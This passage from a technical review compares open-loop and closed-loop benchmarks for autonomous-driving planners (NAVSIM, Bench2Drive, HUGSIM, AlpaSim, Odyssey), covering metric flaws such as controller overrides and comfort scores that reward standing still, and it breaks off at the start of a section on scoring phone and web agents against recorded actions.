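Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage test's scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores over eight-second drives, using 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, which accounts for about 79% of the variation in the closed-loop score. With only the first stage, the correlation was 0.83, or about 69% of the variation. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The two-stage test needs an average of about 13 plans per scene, while an eight-second closed-loop drive needs 80. The correlation stayed above 0.85 when the test used only a quarter of the rendered views.

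These 83 planners did not use cameras either, so the correlation does not show whether the rendered images are good enough. Cao and colleagues tested the images separately by running LTF on three kinds of input.

| Input to LTF | Score |
|---|---|
| Real frames | 62.3 |
| Rendered copies of the same frames | 61.0 |
| Rendered views from the second stage | 44.2 |

Rendering alone lowered LTF's score by 1.3 points. Moving to second-stage positions lowered it by another 16.8, which suggests that unfamiliar positions were a much bigger problem than poor images.

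On the new benchmark's public leaderboard, LTF scores 96.2 for avoiding collisions from real frames but 77.7 from the second-stage views, close to the 77.2 that the ego-state network gets from those views without cameras. LTF is still much better at staying on the road, scoring 70.2 against the ego-state network's 51.9. In March 2026, the overall scores were 14.1 for the ego-state network, 25.1 for LTF, 54.5 for DrivoR and 56.6 for PDM-Closed, which knows the exact map and traffic. These totals are not comparable with those from the first version, because the scenes are harder and the score includes more rules, such as stopping at red lights.

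Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computing. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts how well a policy drives on real roads. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak link between prediction error and driving performance to hold outside CARLA, but did not know whether their more detailed findings would also hold.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) is one of the few studies to include a physical vehicle, a small radio-controlled car. Its score is still based on prediction errors, but weights them by uncertainty. The weighted errors tracked driving performance better than standard open-loop measures. The study leaves tests with full-sized cars in city traffic to future work.

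### Eight planners on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* offers a harder test of the PDM Score, because the closed-loop results come from a different simulator with different roads and scoring. It collects published results for eight camera-based planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes.

| Planner | Avoiding collisions | Progress | PDM Score | Bench2Drive driving score |
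|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

A rank correlation compares only the order of the planners. It is calculated as

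1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of planners and D is the sum of the squared differences between their two ranks. For the PDM Score and the driving score, D is 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/504 = 0.90.

For displacement error, the same formula gives the −0.14 mentioned earlier, not the −0.36 in the paper. The squared rank differences for the seven planners sum to 64, and 1 − (6 × 64)/336 = −0.14. Even this weak link between lower error and better driving depends on one planner, TCP, which has the highest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, so planners with larger errors tended to drive better.

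The −0.14 and the 0.90 come from different sets of planners and from two versions of the driving score that treat slow driving differently. Of the three planners that appear in both tables, UniAD has the lowest displacement error, followed by Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt. Hydra-NeXt has the highest driving score, followed by Hydra-MDP and UniAD, and their PDM Scores follow the same order.

The PDM Score is less helpful for choosing between the best planners. Among the five with the highest PDM Scores, the rank correlation falls to 0.60. Retesting the same model with a different random seed can also change its Bench2Drive result by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring planners in the table.

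Progress scores predicted the driving score better than collision-avoidance scores did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so tiny differences decide their order, while progress ranges from 78.7 to 91.3. The lower correlation therefore does not mean that collisions matter less. It also depends heavily on SafeDrive, which is the best of the eight at avoiding collisions but only fifth in driving score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises to about 0.67.

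The paper attributes SafeDrive's low driving score to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving too slowly. Its own data make this doubtful, because SafeDrive has the third-highest progress of the eight planners, ahead of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both have better driving scores. The paper also explains that the version of the driving score used for these planners reports slow driving separately.

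A one-frame test can also understate an improvement. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a planner that tracks several ways traffic might develop and updates their probabilities as new frames arrive. This tracking raised the planner's PDM Score on NAVSIM from 78.2 to 81.0, but the gains on Bench2Drive were substantially larger. *DriveMind* attributes the difference to NAVSIM's fixed recordings, in which the planner cannot revise its plan as traffic responds.

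### More training for a single design

Planners in these comparisons differ in design, sensors and training data as well as scores. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided these differences in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* by studying a single family of models at Waymo. They trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models receive a map and the positions of road users instead of images, and predict how up to eight road users will move.

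As the researchers used more computing power to train larger models on more data, the models' displacement errors fell. To test whether driving improved too, they briefly trained the models to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users replayed recorded motion, while others were controlled by learned models and could react. Every tenth of a second, the driving model generated 128 possible paths. Software chose one, favoring paths that were close to the others and made more progress, and the car followed it until the next step.

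As training compute grew, the number of failed scenes fell along a curve similar to the one for open-loop error. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They argue that earlier studies found a mismatch because those studies compared planners with different architectures, sizes and training objectives, any of which could affect one score more than the other.

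However, their definition of failure makes the two tests more likely to agree. A scene counts as failed if the car causes a collision, or if it gets much further or much less far than the human driver did. Two of the three conditions therefore measure similarity to the human, as displacement error does. Because the failure count combines all three, it does not show whether collisions fell at the same rate.

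Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) also used a single design in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, but got a different result. They trained a planner that uses cameras and a laser scanner on 10,000 to 4 million recorded demonstrations. Its open-loop error fell in proportion to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188, so ten times as much data cut the error by about 35%.

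For the closed-loop test, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 real scenes in 3D and scored the planner on safety, comfort, traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. The score for traffic rules rose unevenly, while safety and comfort improved quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They conclude that closed-loop performance does not follow the same law as open-loop performance, and that collecting more examples of difficult situations may help more than adding data of every kind.

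Slower gains in a safety score can be consistent with the open-loop trend. Suppose a planner fails in 20% of scenes, and every tenfold increase in data cuts failures by 35%. The failure rate falls to 13% and then to 8.5%, so the success rate rises by 7 points and then by only 4.5. Zheng and colleagues plotted scores like the success rate, which would flatten even if failures kept falling by the same proportion. They also acknowledge that the open-loop and closed-loop tests were not fully aligned, so some of the difference could come from that mismatch.

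Zheng and colleagues compared versions of one planner, so Waymo's explanation about different designs cannot account for this result. The choice of closed-loop measure might explain it. In their study, the measures most closely related to following the human's path improved steadily, and Waymo's definition of failure emphasises the same aspects of driving.

### Changed images and mismatched objectives

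Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of the gap using *BridgeSim*, a simulator that can run planners trained on other benchmarks, including NAVSIM, in closed loop. They attribute the gap to images that look different from those in training, and to training that rewards something other than good closed-loop driving.

To isolate the first cause, the researchers kept the car on its recorded path and changed only the images, from real to simulated. The planners' displacement errors rose sharply. The researchers then trained a network to make the planners' internal representation of the simulated images more like that of real images, which removed much of the added error. They conclude that this part of the gap can largely be closed.

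The second cause is a mismatch in objectives. A planner trained on NAVSIM learns to produce a good four-second path, but in closed loop the car follows only the beginning of each path before the planner makes a new one. Other vehicles may also react. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues had planners generate several candidate paths, then chose among them using either the planner's own learned scores or the true scores from the simulator. Once a drive lasted longer than the four-second plan, the difference in driving performance between the two methods grew, and the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply.

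This comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the training objective. The true scores use the exact map and the exact positions of other vehicles, which the planner must infer from its sensors. A planner with an ideal objective but imperfect vision would also choose worse paths.

DiffusionDriveV2 provides more direct evidence. It is a version of the planner DiffusionDrive that was trained further with rewards from open-loop scoring. According to Zhao and colleagues, this training improved its NAVSIM results. In BridgeSim's eight-second drives, however, it scored 29.8, while the original scored 43.3. It completed less of its route (46% instead of 61%) and was slightly worse at avoiding collisions.

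The table compares five other results from BridgeSim with the PDM Scores that Kirby and colleagues list. The BridgeSim score multiplies the share of the route completed by an average score for safety, rule compliance and comfort.

| Driver | PDM Score | BridgeSim driving score |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 83.8 | 50.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 43.3 |
| DrivoR | 93.1–94.6 | 42.8 |
| RAP | 93.8 | 52.1 |
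| Human | 94.8 | 91.1 |

DrivoR's PDM Score depends on how much training data it received, but every version scores at least 9 points more than LTF on NAVSIM and 7 points less in BridgeSim. RAP and the human are a point apart on NAVSIM but 39 points apart in BridgeSim. BridgeSim tested the planners with simulated images as well as closed-loop driving, so the table does not show how much of the drop comes from each.

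Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no retraining of the planner. It converts the representation of the simulated images as before, chooses between candidate paths with a new scoring rule, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one scores higher. RAP's driving score rose from 52.1 to 80.9, and DiffusionDrive's from 43.3 to 67.8. But the new rule uses much the same measures as the benchmark. It also requires an accurate map and the speeds of nearby vehicles, so some of the improvement may come from information the original planners did not have.

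## Letting the model drive in simulation

In a full closed-loop test, the policy drives until the route ends or the car can't continue. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive takes 200 rounds of rendering images, planning and moving the car, so errors have far more chances to build up than in NAVSIM, where the policy plans only once or twice.

### Streets from a game engine

CARLA uses a game engine to render streets from 3D models of roads, buildings and vehicles. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so it can detect every collision and have other cars react to the one being tested.

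Bench2Drive has become the usual way to test camera-based planners in CARLA. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes it as 220 routes in varied weather, five for each of 44 kinds of traffic situation. The situations test merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. *GraphWorld* (2026) lists the main measures. The driving score is route completion reduced for infractions, as on the CARLA leaderboard, and the success rate is the share of routes completed in the time allowed. An efficiency score compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic, and another score measures comfort.

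### Streets rebuilt from real drives

Other simulators rebuild real streets from recordings. *HUGSIM* (2024) introduced one that uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded camera images, then renders the street from positions the recording car never reached.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, compare HUGSIM with two newer simulators of this kind, AlpaSim, which NVIDIA develops, and Odyssey.

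| Benchmark | Scenes | Other traffic | How a run ends or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 CARLA routes | Can react to the car | Infractions reduce the score |
| HUGSIM | 436 scenarios of up to 100 seconds | Mostly added by script | Ends at a collision or 10 metres off the route |
| AlpaSim | 433 clips of 20 seconds | Replays the recording | Scores 0 after a serious failure |
| Odyssey | 100 city routes of up to 100 seconds | Replays the recording | Continues after a collision |

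HUGSIM's score multiplies route completion by an average score for safety and comfort. AlpaSim uses a simpler rule, described in *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same group as *LaWanle*. A run scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres sideways from the route. Otherwise the score is min(p/0.8, 1), where p is the car's progress as a share of the human driver's. A car that safely covers 60% of the human's distance scores 0.75, and one that covers 80% or more scores 1.

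The rules in AlpaSim and Odyssey favour different driving styles. In AlpaSim, replayed cars often rear-end cars driven by cautious planners. In Odyssey, a planner can hit something and still earn points by finishing the route.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) points out that simulators built from camera recordings have difficulty rendering places far from the original route, or weather very different from that in the recording. NVIDIA instead uses a video model to generate the camera images. AlpaSim calculates where everything has moved and gives the model a simplified drawing of lanes and boxes. The model generates the next frames from this drawing and the earlier frames. Users can add snow, or a mattress on the roof of a car, but there is then no recording of the scene to compare the images with.

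### Driving from memory

Closed-loop tests should expose planners that cannot detect the road or other traffic. AD-MLP, the camera-free network that did well on nuScenes, completes none of Bench2Drive's routes successfully. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) designed a more capable baseline to find out how much a planner needs to know about current traffic.

In one experiment, the planner DrivoR received memories of earlier drives through the same place instead of camera input. Each memory is the planner's internal representation of old camera images, stored with the car's position. The planner receives up to ten memories from within 20 metres, at most one from each drive. The memories can show where the lanes and crossings are and whether a street is usually busy, but not which cars are there now or whether a light is red.

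| Benchmark | Neither | Memories | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 72.9 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 28.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 65.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 29.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| Bench2Drive | 11.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 |

On NAVSIM, the planner with memories scores almost as well as the one with cameras. Löwens and colleagues explain that NAVSIM gives the planner the human driver's speed and acceleration at the start. If the human is already braking and the memories contain a crossing, the planner can keep braking without detecting a pedestrian. It also drives more slowly, which avoids some collisions in a four-second test.

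RealEngine, another simulator built from recordings, allows the most direct comparison because it runs the same 14 NAVSIM scenes in both open and closed loop. The planner with memories scores half a point higher than the one with cameras in open loop, but 16 points lower in closed loop. After the first step of a closed-loop drive, its speed and acceleration result from its own decisions instead of the human driver's. When the simulator adds other vehicles that the planners must react to, the planner with memories scores 28.1 and the one with cameras scores 53.8.

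The difference is only about 4 points on HUGSIM, even though drives there can last almost a minute. Löwens and colleagues attribute the small difference to HUGSIM's nuScenes scenarios, which come from just 12 mostly straight routes. Even a long closed-loop drive tests vision poorly if the car rarely has to react to anything.

### Six planners and 269 turns

Gao and colleagues built *LaWanle* after noticing that planners with near-human NAVSIM scores often failed to make an ordinary right-angle turn in simulation. The benchmark contains 57 turns from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. The car attempts each turn from eight slightly different starting positions or speeds.

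A turn begins 20 metres before the junction and ends 5 metres after it. The planner fails if it causes a collision, leaves the road, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light does not count as a failure. The results exclude turns in which another vehicle causes a collision.

The table shows the share of turns that each of six publicly released planners passed. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 use language models, WA-JEPA predicts how the scene will develop, and "garage" is related to TransFuser.

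| Driver | PDM Score on NAVSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4.3% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13.2% | 37.8% | 54.3% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

On average, the planners passed 36% of the turns, while the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%. The failures in the human drives have harmless explanations. On HUGSIM, the replayed car hit vehicles that the simulator had added, because a replayed car cannot give way. On Odyssey, a corner of the car crossed the edge of the mapped road by less than 80 centimetres.

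Some failures on Odyssey result from earlier ones. If a car takes the wrong exit, the simulator ends the drive and every later turn counts as not reached. This doesn't explain much of the low average, which rises only from 36% to 40% if unreached turns are excluded.

General trouble with simulated driving can't explain the failures of the better planners either. The planners garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR completed 87 to 91% of straight stretches of similar length on Odyssey. UniAD and AutoVLA had trouble on straight roads too, completing only 54% and 67%.

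Other traffic was seldom the cause, as only about a tenth of failed turns ended with the planner causing a collision with another vehicle. But planners can also fail badly in traffic. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier test, modelled on official crash tests and run in rebuilt scenes, in which UniAD collided with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%.

### Why the same planners turn on NAVSIM

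Gao and colleagues tested plans on 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. The four planners they could test succeeded on 86 to 95% of these samples.

The gap between 86–95% and 36% does not isolate the effect of closing the loop, because the two tests also use different pass rules and turns on different streets. On NAVSIM, the car has to turn at least half as far as the human did in four seconds, without causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against traffic or running a red light. In closed loop, it may run the red light but has to get through the whole junction. Gao and colleagues describe the closed-loop rule as the more relaxed one, and it does allow more errors, but it also requires much more driving.

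The NAVSIM samples are also easy. In about half of them, the car is already turning when the plan begins, and every planner continues the turn in at least 99% of those cases. Even at the start of a turn, a plan to go straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so NAVSIM gives it almost the same score as a plan to turn.

Some planners seem to rely on these conditions. WA-JEPA receives a command to turn left or right, but the command has little effect on its plan. Switching the command at a T-junction moved the end of the plan by less than one degree, while the same change turned UniAD's and AutoVLA's plans by about 80 degrees. In NAVSIM's training data, the car's past motion reveals 78% of the turns, so WA-JEPA could learn to turn without using the command. WA-JEPA often misses the turn when the road also continues straight ahead.

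DrivoR uses the navigation command mainly at low speed. Human drivers slow down before a turn, so most NAVSIM turn samples show a slow car. In HUGSIM, DrivoR was typically travelling at 8.6 metres per second when it reached the junctions where it missed a turn. Gao and colleagues took 110 of these missed turns and gave DrivoR a false speed of 2 metres per second. It then turned in 63 cases and passed 33.

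Both planners have learned a shortcut that works on recordings of people who are already making the turn. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in planners that, like DrivoR, choose among scored paths. These planners followed the command that matched the human's drive but had trouble at junctions when given a different one.

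### Four degrees

A planner can pass a turn from one start and fail it from another, which ignored commands don't explain. This happened on 23 to 41% of the HUGSIM turns for most planners, and on 69% for AutoVLA. Most of the failing drives looked much like the passing ones 10 metres before the junction. By 5 metres into the junction, the failing car was further off the human's heading than the passing car in 82% of the pairs Gao and colleagues compared.

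To test whether such small errors cause failures, the researchers selected turns that a planner normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Without correction, this would put the car 0.7 metres off course after 10 metres. They tested garage, WA-JEPA and their own planner.

| Change at the junction | garage | Their planner | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 4° towards the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 failed | 5 of 27 failed | 0 of 44 failed |
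| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 failed | 0 of 26 failed | 14 of 44 failed |
| Moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 failed | 1 of 54 failed | 0 of 88 failed |

In the direction it handled worse, each planner failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it would have passed without the rotation. When nothing was changed, the simulator reproduced the original drives exactly, so these failures are not random variation between runs.

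The researchers then did the reverse with failed turns. Before each plan reached the controller, they rotated it to correct the car's heading error relative to the human's path. The typical correction was 0.7 degrees in AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees in Odyssey. With these corrections, the car completed 36 of the 71 turns across the two simulators, compared with three when the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction. The correction requires the human's path, so it could not be used in a real car, but it shows that many of the failed plans needed only a small change to succeed.

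Gao and colleagues also measured how often garage's plans went wrong inside AlpaSim junctions, counting a plan as wrong if its position two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human's path. Plans were wrong in 2 to 3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12% when garage had driven there itself. The 12% comes from only 69 frames, but the increase is what we would expect from distribution shift.

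In failing drives, the car was typically only 0.2 to 0.5 metres from the human's path when the model produced its first wrong plan. Cars in successful drives were often further from the path, so the direction of the drift seems to matter more than the distance.

### Teaching a lane-keeping model to turn

If planners fail because they correct their own errors poorly, training on those errors should help. Gao and colleagues tried this with the model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane but isn't designed to turn at junctions. They left its vision network unchanged and trained the remaining 5% of its parameters in two stages.

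Training on recordings of human driving raised the model's pass rate on the AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%. In the next stage, DAgger, the model drove in AlpaSim while software labelled each position it reached with a route back to the path the human had driven. This raised the pass rate to 76%. The pass rate also rose on simulators not used in the DAgger training, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

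More than half of the gain in AlpaSim thus came from ordinary recordings. When the researchers trained the model without the corrective examples, which are based on its own mistakes, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator. This drop may understate the examples' value, because the training also penalised plans that came too close to the edge of the road, and *Lao Siji* reports that this penalty can partly replace the corrective examples.

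Training on artificial mistakes was less useful. The researchers pushed the car off course at junctions and trained the model to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, while a model given the same amount of extra training without pushes recovered from 14. But it passed no more of the turns it drove by itself, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 points lower. It had learned to return to the simulator's route line, which in Odyssey is often metres from the actual lane.

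The trained model's lead on Odyssey should be interpreted with caution. Most of it comes from reaching junctions that other planners never reach. On the 46 turns that every planner reached, the model passed 47%, behind garage, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and Alpamayo 1.5, although none of the differences was statistically clear. In addition, 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes overlap with drives used to train the model. Gao and colleagues found no measurable advantage on those scenes, but they could rule out only a large one.

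### A controller that did the steering

Closed-loop scores can be misleading too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often ignores the planner's steering.

The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres along the planned path and another towards a point on the official route. It uses the route angle if that is smaller or if the car is far enough off course. For example, if the planner steers 20 degrees left to avoid a stopped car but the route angle is only 2 degrees, the controller applies 2 degrees and drives towards the stopped car. Perhaps more often, the controller helps by bringing a drifting car back to the route, as an open-loop test does when it returns the car to the recorded path.

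In some scenarios, the controller replaced the planner's steering in more than half of the frames. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this override and retested UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a ten-route development subset of Bench2Drive. They also tested a car that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the route point.

| Planner | Controller | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
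|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Steers towards the route | 48.57 | 2 of 10 |
| UniAD | Standard | 53.42 | 3 of 10 |
| UniAD | Always follows the planner | 19.76 | 0 of 10 |
| VAD | Standard | 52.37 | 3 of 10 |
| VAD | Always follows the planner | 52.49 | 3 of 10 |

On these ten routes, a trivial baseline that was given the route and drove at constant speed scored within five points of UniAD and VAD, which are full camera-based planners. UniAD lost most of its score when it had to do its own steering instead of relying on the standard controller. VAD's score hardly changed, so the standard controller does not necessarily inflate a planner's score.

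A second problem is that the route points at test time differed from those in the training data, which lowered the scores of both UniAD and VAD. The point was usually about 5 metres ahead in training, but typically 65 metres ahead when UniAD drove in the test. When the researchers moved the point closer, UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

Ten routes are too few for precise comparisons. *WorkIng* does not rank its two closely matched planners, because it has only a single run over 85 routes. The effect on UniAD also looks smaller on the full benchmark of 220 routes, where UniAD scored 37.6 with both corrections, compared with a published score of 45.8. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues do not report a result for the constant-speed car on the full benchmark. Other camera-free planners do badly there, with a driving score of 18.1 for AD-MLP and 11.6 for DrivoR without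 cameras or memories, but they did not have the route point to steer towards.

### Comfortable because it is stuck

A more basic fault in Bench2Drive's comfort score is that it rewards a car for standing still. The software divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within certain limits, as they always do when the car is stationary. If a car drives for 20 seconds without a comfortable segment and then gets stuck for 60 seconds, its comfort score is 60/80 = 75%.

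Errors in the calculation make real driving look worse than it is. The software treats data recorded 20 times a second as if it had been recorded 10 times a second, which doubles the measured jerk. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so those rates appear about 57 times too high.

Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. VAD and UniAD had the highest comfort scores and the lowest driving scores, and both stood still for almost half the test. Correcting the calculation lowered the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided the drives by distance instead of time, so that standing still added no comfortable segments, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

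The error had also made models with higher driving scores appear less comfortable. With the corrected measure, comfort and driving score had no clear relationship once the researchers accounted for speed, although eight models are too few to rule out a weak one.

### A human score of 0.15

On HUGSIM, the recorded human drive scores 0.88 in scenarios without added vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. The gap shows how strongly the added traffic affects the score, but not how well a person would drive, because the recording can't brake or swerve in response. The simulator adds vehicles in 81% of the scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them into the tested car.

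HUGSIM's total score is therefore a poor measure of ordinary driving. Garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46, but garage passes 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passes 68%. For the three planners Gao and colleagues examined, failed turns accounted for only 8 to 12% of the points lost.

Parts of the score can also favour a car that barely moves. In *Lao Siji*'s comparison of seven models, the original openpilot model had the best HUGSIM scores for avoiding collisions and keeping a safe time to collision, but it often stalled and covered only 22% of the route on average. The total score reflected this, and the model ranked last.

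HUGSIM also scores the path the planner proposes instead of the one the car drives, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out. A small change to the plan can therefore have a large effect on the score. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) smoothed each plan before it reached the controller, moving only the points between the path already driven and the plan's final point. On HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes, this raised UniAD's score from 27.8 to 37.3 and another planner, VaVAM's, from 23.1 to 39.6. The average displacement error changed by only 3 centimetres in each case.

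Some of the improvement may come from HUGSIM's comfort rule, which rewards smooth plans. But smoothing also more than doubled VaVAM's score in AlpaSim, where comfort does not count, so the driving itself improved too. Before smoothing, 44% of VaVAM's planned positions required acceleration, jerk or turning beyond HUGSIM's limits. Displacement error compares each position with the recording separately, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be for a car to get from one position to the next.

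Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that displacement error is a poor measure of safe driving. VaVAM's plans were typically 1.2 metres from the human's path in runs that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres from it in completed runs. Some of this difference may arise because a collision ends the run early, giving the car less time to move away from that path.

### Home advantage

Planners also tend to do best in the simulator where their developers trained or tested them. *LaWanle* includes five models with such a simulator, counting the retrained openpilot model. They passed an average of 64% of turns in their own simulator and 36% in the other two. In AlpaSim, the three models developed there passed 54 to 76% of turns, and none of the other four passed more than 19%.

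Memorised streets are probably not the main reason. At least 46 of AlpaSim's 57 turns come from recordings that were not used to train Alpamayo 1.5, which still passed 66% of them. Developers may keep the versions that score well in their chosen simulator, and their planners may also suit its cameras and controller. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one similar to AlpaSim's, their planner passed only 6 of 12 turns it had passed before, because the new controller followed its plans differently and made the car cut corners.

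If developers choose a design because it scores well in AlpaSim, part of any later improvement in AlpaSim scores may not carry over to other simulators or to real roads.

### Do simulators rank planners as roads would?

To validate a simulator's ranking, researchers would have to test the same planners in simulation and in real cars, then compare the two rankings. Gao and colleagues' comparison includes no road tests, but it shows how far the simulators agree with each other. The table combines overall scores from *LaWanle* and *Lao Siji*.

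| Planner | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 55.2 | 0.457 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 0.610 | 19.4 | 0.329 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 24.4 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 36.2 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 13.6 | 0.280 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 0.119 | 4.6 | 0.327 |

For these six planners, the rank correlation is 0.77 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, 0.66 between Odyssey and HUGSIM, and 0.43 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. For the five planners NAVSIM covers, its rank correlation is 0.40 with AlpaSim, 0.30 with Odyssey, and −0.10 with HUGSIM. There are too few planners to estimate these correlations precisely, and three of the HUGSIM scores are nearly tied. Still, the three simulators rank the planners differently, so at most one can exactly match the ranking on real roads.

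Some parts of the simulation look sound. When garage received images from the human driver's positions in AlpaSim junctions, 2 to 3% of its plans went wrong, whether the images were real or rendered. Poor rendering therefore doesn't explain its failures in those junctions, at least close to the recorded path. The recorded human drives also pass every AlpaSim turn, but this is weak evidence because the scenes were built from those drives.

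Other parts of the simulation are less realistic. Odyssey's map puts the edge of the road 1 to 6 metres inside the actual kerb, so a car that fails for leaving the road may still be on tarmac. Replayed traffic causes rear-end collisions that a real driver behind would probably avoid, and these collisions also affect company results. NVIDIA reports that its driving model based on OmniDreams had collisions in 4.2% of cases on its own dataset, compared with 6.9% for its earlier Alpamayo 1.5. Fewer rear-end collisions accounted for 2.3 points of that 2.7-point improvement. The result does not show that either model would be safer on a road.

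The openpilot model allows an indirect comparison between simulated and real driving. According to *Lao Siji*, drivers use its speed control every day on real roads, but in simulation its plans tend to slow the car to a stop. The simulated images or the researchers' software could be the cause. On the road, openpilot also has a human driver, who can press the accelerator when the car stops for no reason.

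## How agents are scored against recorded actions

A closed-loop test of a software agent can run the actual program, which avoids the doubts in driving tests about whether simulated streets and traffic are realistic. Many researchers still score agents against recorded actions, however, and those scores can overstate or understate how well an agent performs.

### Scoring one step at a time

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that runs five static tests of phone agents. As in the earlier flight example, the agent receives a recorded screen and the person's previous actions, then names its next action, such as a tap at certain coordinates. The test then continues to the next recorded screen, whether or not that action matches the person's.

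The rules for a match depend on the benchmark. In Mind2Web, the agent has to choose the right page element and the right operation. Zheng and colleagues also report operation F1, which measures partial agreement by comparing the words of the agent's operation with those of the recorded one. If the person's operation was "type 12 March" and the agent's is "type 13 March", two of the three words agree and the F1 score is 0.67, but the step still counts as a failure.

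AndroidControl contains 15,283 recorded tasks from 833 phone apps, averaging 5.5 steps each. Researchers can give the agent a high-level instruction, which states only the goal of the task, or low-level instructions, which describe each step. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the best version of the UI-TARS agent matched 95% of recorded actions with low-level instructions and 79% with high-level ones. Low-level instructions mainly require the agent to find the right place on the screen, while high-level ones also require it to decide what to do, and some of the decisions scored as wrong may be valid alternatives.

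Whether a tap counts as correct can depend on how much inaccuracy a test allows. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses two rules on AndroidControl. A tap counts as a successful step only if it lands inside the target element. A separate measure of aim accepts any tap within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded point, which is 151 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels wide. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents on tasks for older adults, allows 50 pixels, so a tap 100 pixels away on that screen would pass the aim measure but fail ElderBench's rule.

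### Matching tool calls

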